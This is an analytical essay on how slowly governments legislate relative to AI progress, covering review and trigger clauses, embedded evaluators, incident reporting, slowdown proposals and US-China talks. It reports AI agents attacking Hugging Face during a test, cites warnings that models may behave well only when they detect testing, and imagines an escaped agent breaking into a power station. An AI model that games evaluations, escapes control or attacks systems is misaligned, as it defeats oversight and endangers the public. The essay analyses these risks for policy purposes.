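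Recent EU history fits Scheuerman's account well. Under Article 122 of an EU treaty, the Commission can propose emergency economic measures and the Council can adopt them without the European Parliament. The Commission made five such proposals between 2010 and 2020, but 14 between 2020 and 2023. The Parliament complained that its committees often did not learn why the Commission had chosen this route or what the final text would say. It has since changed its rules to require the Commission's president to explain the choice to members.

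The American response to the 2026 break-ins fits the pattern less well. President Trump acted before Congress did, but through a voluntary accord and a demand for incident reports with no stated penalty. A president can act faster than a legislature, but without a supporting law he may only be able to request compliance.

Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* extends the claim to courts, which it describes as increasingly marginalised, along with parliaments, because they slow decisions down. That does not fit the history of social media in the United States, where courts have narrowed Section 230 more than Congress has.

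Kees van Kersbergen, a political scientist at Aarhus University, and Barbara Vis added in 2022 that faster change also puts more new problems on the political agenda. Delays can then grow even if each law takes no longer than before. Suppose a parliament can deal with ten new problems a year but 12 arrive. After ten years, 20 problems are waiting, and a new one waits two years before anyone starts on it. OSHA's changing priorities had much the same effect, and the British government gave lack of time as its reason for not reforming the embryo law in 2026.

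*High Speed Society, Slow Motion Democracy*, van Kersbergen's plan for research on eight democracies, describes the resulting dilemma. A government can bypass democratic procedures to act quickly, or follow them and solve problems too late. He expects either choice to make people more disillusioned with democracy. He accepts that theories of acceleration are imprecise about causes and need much better evidence. The EU's urgent laws suggest that the dilemma is less strict than he describes, because an elected parliament can decide within weeks when its members agree.

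Open government may also have advantages that make up for its slowness. In *The 30-Day problem* (2026), Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, responds to a Pentagon directive requiring the armed forces to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of public release. She accepts that an authoritarian government can introduce a system faster, but argues that without independent scrutiny its mistakes go uncorrected. Her example is China's COVID-tracking apps, which she says wrongly confined millions of people. She gives no source for most of her claims about China, so they are weak evidence.

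The AI Act, which improved during its slow negotiations, supports her argument better. But openness helps only if people find the mistake before it does serious damage and someone then has the power to correct it.

### Whether AI is a normal technology

These arguments mostly assume that AI's effects arrive as quickly as its capabilities improve. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject that assumption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They argue that after a method is invented, companies still have to turn it into useful products, people have to start using them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the whole factory, which took decades.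 Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because users there demand more reliability and regulators impose stricter rules.

If they are right, less changes while a legislature deliberates than one would guess from charts of AI capability. At the recent rate, METR's time horizon grows about 40-fold in two years. But suppose employees use AI for 2% of their working hours when a parliament starts work on a bill, and for 8% two years later. The hours in which AI could make a mistake at work would have grown only fourfold, which is a much easier problem for the parliament.

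Adoption figures partly support them. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, as van Kersbergen notes. Yet a survey cited by Narayanan and Kapoor found that although about 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. People take longer to reorganise their work around a free chatbot than to try it. But these figures are more than two years old, and some organisations are trying to adopt AI faster. The Pentagon's 30-day rule shows that organisations in a dangerous field will not always choose to be cautious, though it does not show that soldiers are using the newest models.

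The incidents of 2026 show a bigger gap in the argument. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so the attack did not depend on how many customers used them. Slow adoption across the economy gives a government more time to deal with AI in hiring or accounting, but not with a model that can do damage before its developer sells it, or with a few criminals who start using a model the day it is released.

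Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that ordinary defences stopped the attack. The attack does not show that AI will soon cause a catastrophe, but it does show that slow adoption cannot be the only protection and that a rule about testing has to be in force before any release.

### Famous delays and forgotten successes

Most of the cases in the table are famous because governance was late or the danger was great. Few people outside law schools have heard of the English telex case of 1955, because the decision caused no scandal. A list of well-known cases therefore makes late governance look more common than it is.

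This bias could be large. Suppose 100 technologies need a new rule and 80 get one in time. Suppose also that historians write about 10 of the 20 late cases but only 2 of the 80 that were on time. A reader who relied on those 12 histories would conclude that governance is late 83% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

Famous cases are still useful for studying causes. Germany's 1884 plan shows that American states could have acted sooner, regardless of how historians chose it as an example. But nine cases cannot show how often each cause operates, or what share of all technologies develops faster than the law.

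Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* similarly complains that critics of American rulemaking rely on anecdotes, such as one about a worker safety rule that sat for three years in a White House review office. Cato is a libertarian think tank with its own doubts about regulation, but it is right about the anecdotes. GAO's averages are better evidence because they include rules that hardly anyone remembers. But the averages do not show that those rules were late, since an agency may have started work long before anyone needed the result.

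The averages are also biased in the opposite direction, because they count only finished rules and so make lawmaking look faster than it is. OSHA began work on a silica dust standard in 1997 and had not finished it by 2012, so GAO's 58 standards did not include it. According to Safety+Health, the standard eventually took more than 19 years. In the EU, governments twice rejected provisional deals on a 2016 proposal to coordinate social security, and the proposal was still unfinished in 2024. The averages also leave out problems for which nobody ever drafted a rule.

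## Ways to govern a capability before it arrives

A simple calculation, which is only illustrative, shows why it matters when a legislature starts work. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive at some point in the next T months, with every date equally likely. A rule against it will take L months to come into force, where L is no greater than T. The chance that the capability arrives before the rule is L/T. If it does, it arrives on average halfway through the wait, which leaves L/2 months without a rule. The expected time without a rule is therefore

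(L/T) × (L/2) = L²/2T.

The table uses a T of 60 months.

| Legislature's choice | L | Expected months without a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start today and take three years | 36 | 10.8 |
| Start in a year and take three years | 48 | 19.2 |
| Start today and take one year | 12 | 1.2 |

A year's delay nearly doubles the exposure because the formula squares L. For the same reason, speeding up the law helps more than slowing the technology by the same factor. With L at 36 and T at 60, the exposure is 10.8 months. Doubling T cuts it to 5.4 months, while halving L cuts it to 2.7.

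The formula counts every month without a rule as equally harmful, although a capability might cause no harm for a year or irreversible damage in its first week. It also assumes that the rule works from the day it takes effect. Above all, it leaves out the harm a bad rule can do, since such a rule might ban useful products, miss the real danger and be hard to repeal. Waiting a year adds 8.4 months of expected exposure in this example, so it makes sense only if what legislators learn in that year outweighs the added exposure.

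### Waiting until the problem takes shape

Dean Ball, the lead writer of President Trump's AI Action Plan, thinks legislators still have a lot to learn. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that a democratic government should mostly react, because the people are supposed to want something before the government does it. He also thinks a policy imposed on millions of people needs more certainty than a private bet about the future.

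Ball's main worry is path dependency, meaning that early choices restrict later ones. AI companies might one day become so rich that they threaten everyone else's freedom, and models that anyone can download might then be a useful counterweight. A law written today to stop rogue AI could make such models illegal. Ball admits that downloadable models may be a terrible idea, but he thinks nobody knows enough yet to decide. He puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%, so he is not assuming that progress will be slow.

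In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argues more broadly for relying on general laws about negligence, contracts and crime, which judges can apply to new cases as they arise. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church, for example, called printing a "divine art" before it came to see the press as a threat. Dickinson argues that legislators know too little about a fast-moving technology to write good special rules for it, and that large companies tend to shape the rules that do pass. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify ages, the small network Bluesky left the state, while its bigger competitors could afford to comply.

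General law works well for many new problems, as the English telex case showed. But negligence law deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $2 billion. The company can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is $100 million. If it looked only at its own finances, it would not spend $500 million on a precaution that removed the risk, even though the expected saving to society would be four times the cost.

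Ball largely accepts this point. He told Wiblin that markets, insurance and liability do not deal efficiently with very unlikely catastrophes, and that government is best placed to handle them. He supports early action against well-defined threats, as in biosecurity, and favours transparency rules and whistleblower protection because they would help in almost any future. He opposed California's SB 1047 but supported SB 53 a year later, after new reasoning models impressed him. His position is easier to defend than Dickinson's because it accounts for harms that a court cannot put right afterwards.

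Ball and his critics still disagree about how much evidence should justify a larger step. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of proof can distort policy. AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. Familiar, measurable harms are also easier to study than unprecedented ones, so a government that waits for proof will tend to neglect unprecedented harms. The tobacco industry delayed regulation for decades by calling for more research. *Pitfalls* proposes starting with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document models, report incidents and let outsiders assess risks.

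A defender of waiting can reply that without evidence, a legislature cannot know which restriction to choose. The scientists at Asilomar had too little evidence and overestimated the danger. This objection justifies caution about bans, but it is a weak argument against a rule that only makes companies disclose what they know. Since Ball also supports some disclosure rules, the remaining dispute is over limits on what companies may build or release. Waiting to set such limits is reasonable if the first accidents will be small enough to learn from, but nobody can promise that about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

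### Rules that can change without a new law

Legislators can limit the harm from an early mistake by making the rule easier to change. A review clause requires someone to re-examine the rule by a certain date, and an expiry clause ends it unless the legislature votes to renew it. A legislature can also let an agency revise the details, as the EU did with its compute threshold.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has one of the most successful procedures of this kind. Adding a new chemical to the treaty requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it, but tightening the limits on a chemical already covered requires only an "adjustment". The secretariat circulates the proposed adjustment at least six months before a meeting, and the member countries try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide,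 as long as they include a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones. The new limit normally binds every member, including any that voted against it, six months after formal notice.

Panels of experts review the science and the available alternatives at least every four years, so members can reconsider the limits without waiting for a crisis. The table shows how quickly members tightened the limits on the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans.

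| Agreed | Limit for developed countries | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Half of the 1986 level by the late 1990s | Original treaty |
| 1990 | Zero by 2000 | Adjustment |
| 1992 | Zero by 1996, except for essential uses | Adjustment |

Amendments take longer than adjustments because countries have to ratify them. Members agreed in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, a group of chemicals that warm the climate, but the United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022.

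CFCs were an easier problem than AI, however. Governments could measure them in tonnes, a few companies made most of them, and the largest manufacturers came to expect profits from substitutes. Dangerous capabilities have no comparable unit, and a company that gives up a more capable model may have nothing equally profitable to sell instead. The narrow scope of the power to change limits by vote is still worth copying. Countries could accept being outvoted on a limit because the same vote could not add a chemical they had never agreed to control. An AI law could similarly let an agency replace an outdated test without letting it create new duties.

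Expiry clauses have a mixed record. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Useful rules can also lapse despite broad support. The American programme for protecting dangerous chemical plants from terrorists lapsed in July 2023, days after the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, because one senator blocked a quick vote. When a rule has an expiry date, deadlock benefits its opponents, because the rule ends unless legislators renew it. Expiry dates therefore suit rules that would do more harm by staying too long than by ending too soon, such as emergency surveillance powers. For a rule against catastrophic accidents, a review date without automatic expiry would be safer.

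### Triggers written into law

A legislature can also pass a law now and have its main duties begin only when a stated condition is met. Such a law works like the companies' if-then commitments, except that a company cannot drop it when competition increases. But legislators have to decide what to measure, who will test for it and how to handle false alarms.

Regulators can estimate training compute before a model exists, but compute becomes a worse guide to what a model can do as methods improve. Tests of a particular capability measure the danger more directly, though they require at least a partly trained model. Counting incidents requires no prediction, but by then someone may already be hurt. A law could use compute to choose which models to test, test results to decide which models need safeguards, and incidents to find where the tests failed.

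Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, works out such a system for robots that run on general AI models. He divides the lag into three parts that a government could measure:

- Observational lag is the time until officials can reliably see where companies use the robots and how they change people's work.
- Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response.
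- Distributive lag is the time from a measurable effect on wages, hours or jobs to the arrival of help for the workers or regions affected.

A response counts as substantive if it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review, activates a funded programme or delivers material support. Statements and consultations do not count. By this standard, the FTC's investigation counted as a response, but the White House Accord of September 2026 did not end the lag over AI agents. Liu also wants governments to record how much of an industry their data covers, because a regulator that reacts within a week to the 10% of robots it knows about has still not dealt with the other 90%.

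His example is a warehouse company that uses mobile robots. A review would begin if the robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. It would also begin if one platform controlled more than half of the automated work in a region. The review could lead to advance notice for workers, retraining partly paid for by the company, or an inquiry into competition.

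Suppose robot hours rise by 25%, from 100,000 to 125,000, and workers' hours on the affected tasks fall by 12%, from 200,000 to 176,000. These changes trigger a review. If the company relabels 5,000 hours of other work as affected tasks, workers' recorded hours fall only to 181,000, a drop of 9.5%, which is too small to trigger a review. Liu expects companies to try such tricks and suggests records that outsiders can audit, independent checks and regular changes to the thresholds.

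Liu acknowledges that he has not tested these numbers and that there is still little data on such robots. His triggers also deal with lost work, where a slightly wrong threshold does limited damage before someone corrects it. A threshold for a biological weapon would have to be far enough below the danger to allow for error, which makes false alarms more common.

False alarms are a serious problem even with a good test. Suppose companies submit 100 models a year, two of which are dangerous, and the test gives the right answer 95% of the time for both kinds. It will catch 1.9 of the dangerous models on average, but it will also flag

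98 × 0.05 = 4.9

of the safe ones. About 72% of the alarms are false. If the law banned every model that failed, companies would soon have good reason to campaign against it. If failure leads instead to a second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, the number of safe models flagged falls to about 0.25. The cost is that the two tests together miss almost 10% of the dangerous models, compared with 5% for the first test alone. The first failure should therefore bring quick, temporary precautions, such as tighter security and a delay of a few weeks, while the second test takes place.

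The developer knows its model best and can test it most cheaply, but it benefits from a result just below the threshold. A public body doesn't have this conflict of interest, but it needs access to the model and people who know how to test it. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model might behave well only during tests. This is a reason not to rely on any single test, whoever runs it.

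### Evaluators, incident reports and AI for regulators

A trigger is useless if nobody in government can tell whether a model has reached it. Governments can hire and train testers before they agree on any restriction, as Britain did with its AI Security Institute. The downside is small compared with that of a bad law, and it shortens L because officials do not have to start learning after an accident. The EU, by contrast, appointed its scientific panel ten months after its model rules began.

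A public tester without legal powers depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests, and those companies can hire away its best staff. But the alternative is to legislate without any independent expertise. Governments can also give the tester stronger powers later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants independent testing backed by government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

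Incident reporting is most useful when it includes near misses. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator normally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Investigators learn from these reports about errors that hurt nobody but could cause a crash next time. SB 53 mostly leaves out near misses.

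Copying this system for AI would be difficult because there are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name might not hide its identity. A legislature could instead protect the employee who reports and promise not to use the report itself as evidence against the company, though prosecutors could still act on facts they found elsewhere. Even a system with generous protections only collects incidents that somebody has noticed, and Anthropic took months to notice its first visa application.

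Embedded evaluators might notice more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposes giving outside specialists ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for a law, and OpenAI promised to match it. Amodei reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November.

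Evaluators seem to have less access than they were promised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), writes that the companies have not given them full employee-like access, in order to protect intellectual property. He still considers the commitment excellent. Anthropic's removal of evidence from METR's study suggests that evaluators also need a right to pass confidential findings to a public authority, so that the state can see trade secrets without exposing them to competitors.

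Banking also shows that access alone is not enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had identified problems but had not acted forcefully enough. Likewise, when an AI evaluator finds a problem, somebody would need the power to stop the work and a deadline for deciding whether to do so.

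Regulators can also use AI. Ball told Wiblin that while drafting the AI Action Plan he asked models to list every legal power the government had on a given issue, and they did it very well. Young officials already use models to draft statutes, although a model makes mistakes if simply asked to write a whole one. Ball also described legal and budgetary obstacles. Freedom of information laws may treat an official's questions to a chatbot as public records, and an agency that has cut staff cannot easily spend the saved salaries on software. Some officials therefore use their personal accounts, which leaves their employer with no record of what they asked.

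AI could speed up research, drafting and the reading of public comments. It would do much less to resolve disagreement, which causes many of the longest delays. Regulators would come to depend on products made by the companies they supervise, so an agency should at least check important work with a second company's model, or with an open model run on its own computers.

### Slowing the technology

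The remaining option is to lengthen T. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" proposed this in July 2026, and Amodei took up the idea in September. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of that time. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved group of agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

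Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, continues with common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and ends with international agreements. He does not want to halt training, but he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use the time well.

The same condition applies to legislators. In the earlier example, two extra years would raise T from 60 to 84 months and cut the expected time without a rule from 10.8 months to 7.7. But if legislators responded to the slowdown by starting a year later, L would rise to 48 months and the expected time without a rule to 13.7, longer than the 10.8 months expected with no slowdown.

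The second essay, published on 30 November, is more specific. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. He also wants safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further, and a waiting period before a new model may help build its successor. Common Dreams reports that he suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has already set itself a 14-day wait, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

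The waiting period is meant to stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with no human involved, from accelerating without limit. If each generation has to wait 90 days before it works on the next, there can be at most about four generations a year, however fast the research becomes. A 14-day wait allows 26. Neither wait limits how much each generation can improve on the last. A company might also update one model continuously and deny that it had built a new one, so the law would need a definition that covered both new models and continuous updates.

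Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Individual delays help, but they depend on each company's judgement of its own product. They also hurt a company most when its rivals keep going, which is why Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause. Companies cannot easily solve this by agreeing to hold back products together, since such agreements between competitors may break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

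Trump's objection is about national power. He rejected the September proposal because "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei shares part of this worry and writes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Freedom Bunker reports his estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait would use up a quarter to half of that lead if Chinese developers did not wait too. Amodei would protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips to China and preventing the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

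Other critics distrust whoever would control the pace. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei discusses at length how to make AI behave but not how to make the regulator behave. He also expects rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Anthropic would benefit from a slowdown that preserved its position, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote. These concerns are reasons to have someone other than Anthropic set the limits and to apply them only to the most advanced developers, but they do not show that Amodei's account of the danger is wrong.

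Some legislators think he asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Congress had passed neither a ban nor a speed limit by early December. Democratic leaders have called for legislation but may face resistance from the White House (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

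### Verification and the talks with China

Each side of a shared limit needs a way to check that the other is keeping to it. In SiliconANGLE's *Pacing AI won't solve the governance gap* (2026), Emre Kazim compares this problem to the one posed by the 1972 SALT I agreements on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory, so it and the United States checked each other with satellites and similar technology. Kazim supports independent verification of AI companies but doubts that a collective slowdown would last. A company can let evaluators in and still compete as fast as it likes, but slowing down would mean giving up sales.

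His distinction is useful, but a satellite could verify much less about AI than it could about missiles. It can photograph a data centre and help estimate its power use, but it cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, let alone whether an AI system is designing its successor. A waiting period would be especially hard to check from outside. Embedded evaluators could check it from inside a company, but China and the United States would each have to admit evaluators the other trusted, which is close to what Stalin refused in 1946.

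The two governments have so far agreed on easier things. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

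After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. Without a text, it is unclear which decisions the agreement covers, or whether a commander who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved enough. Presidents Biden and Xi had already made a narrower but clearer agreement in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

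Nothing announced by the end of November limits how fast either country develops AI. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Alberto recounts that China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers. The proposal does ask China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts its access to chips. Disputes over those chips remained unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An American government might have to ease some chip restrictions in return for a slowdown, and would then lose part of the lead that made slowing down seem safe.

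The incident channel requires much less trust, because each government chooses what to report. It could still prevent a serious mistake. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese power station, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the United States had attacked them. A call from Washington would give them a reason to wait before retaliating, even though it would not prove that the break-in was an accident.
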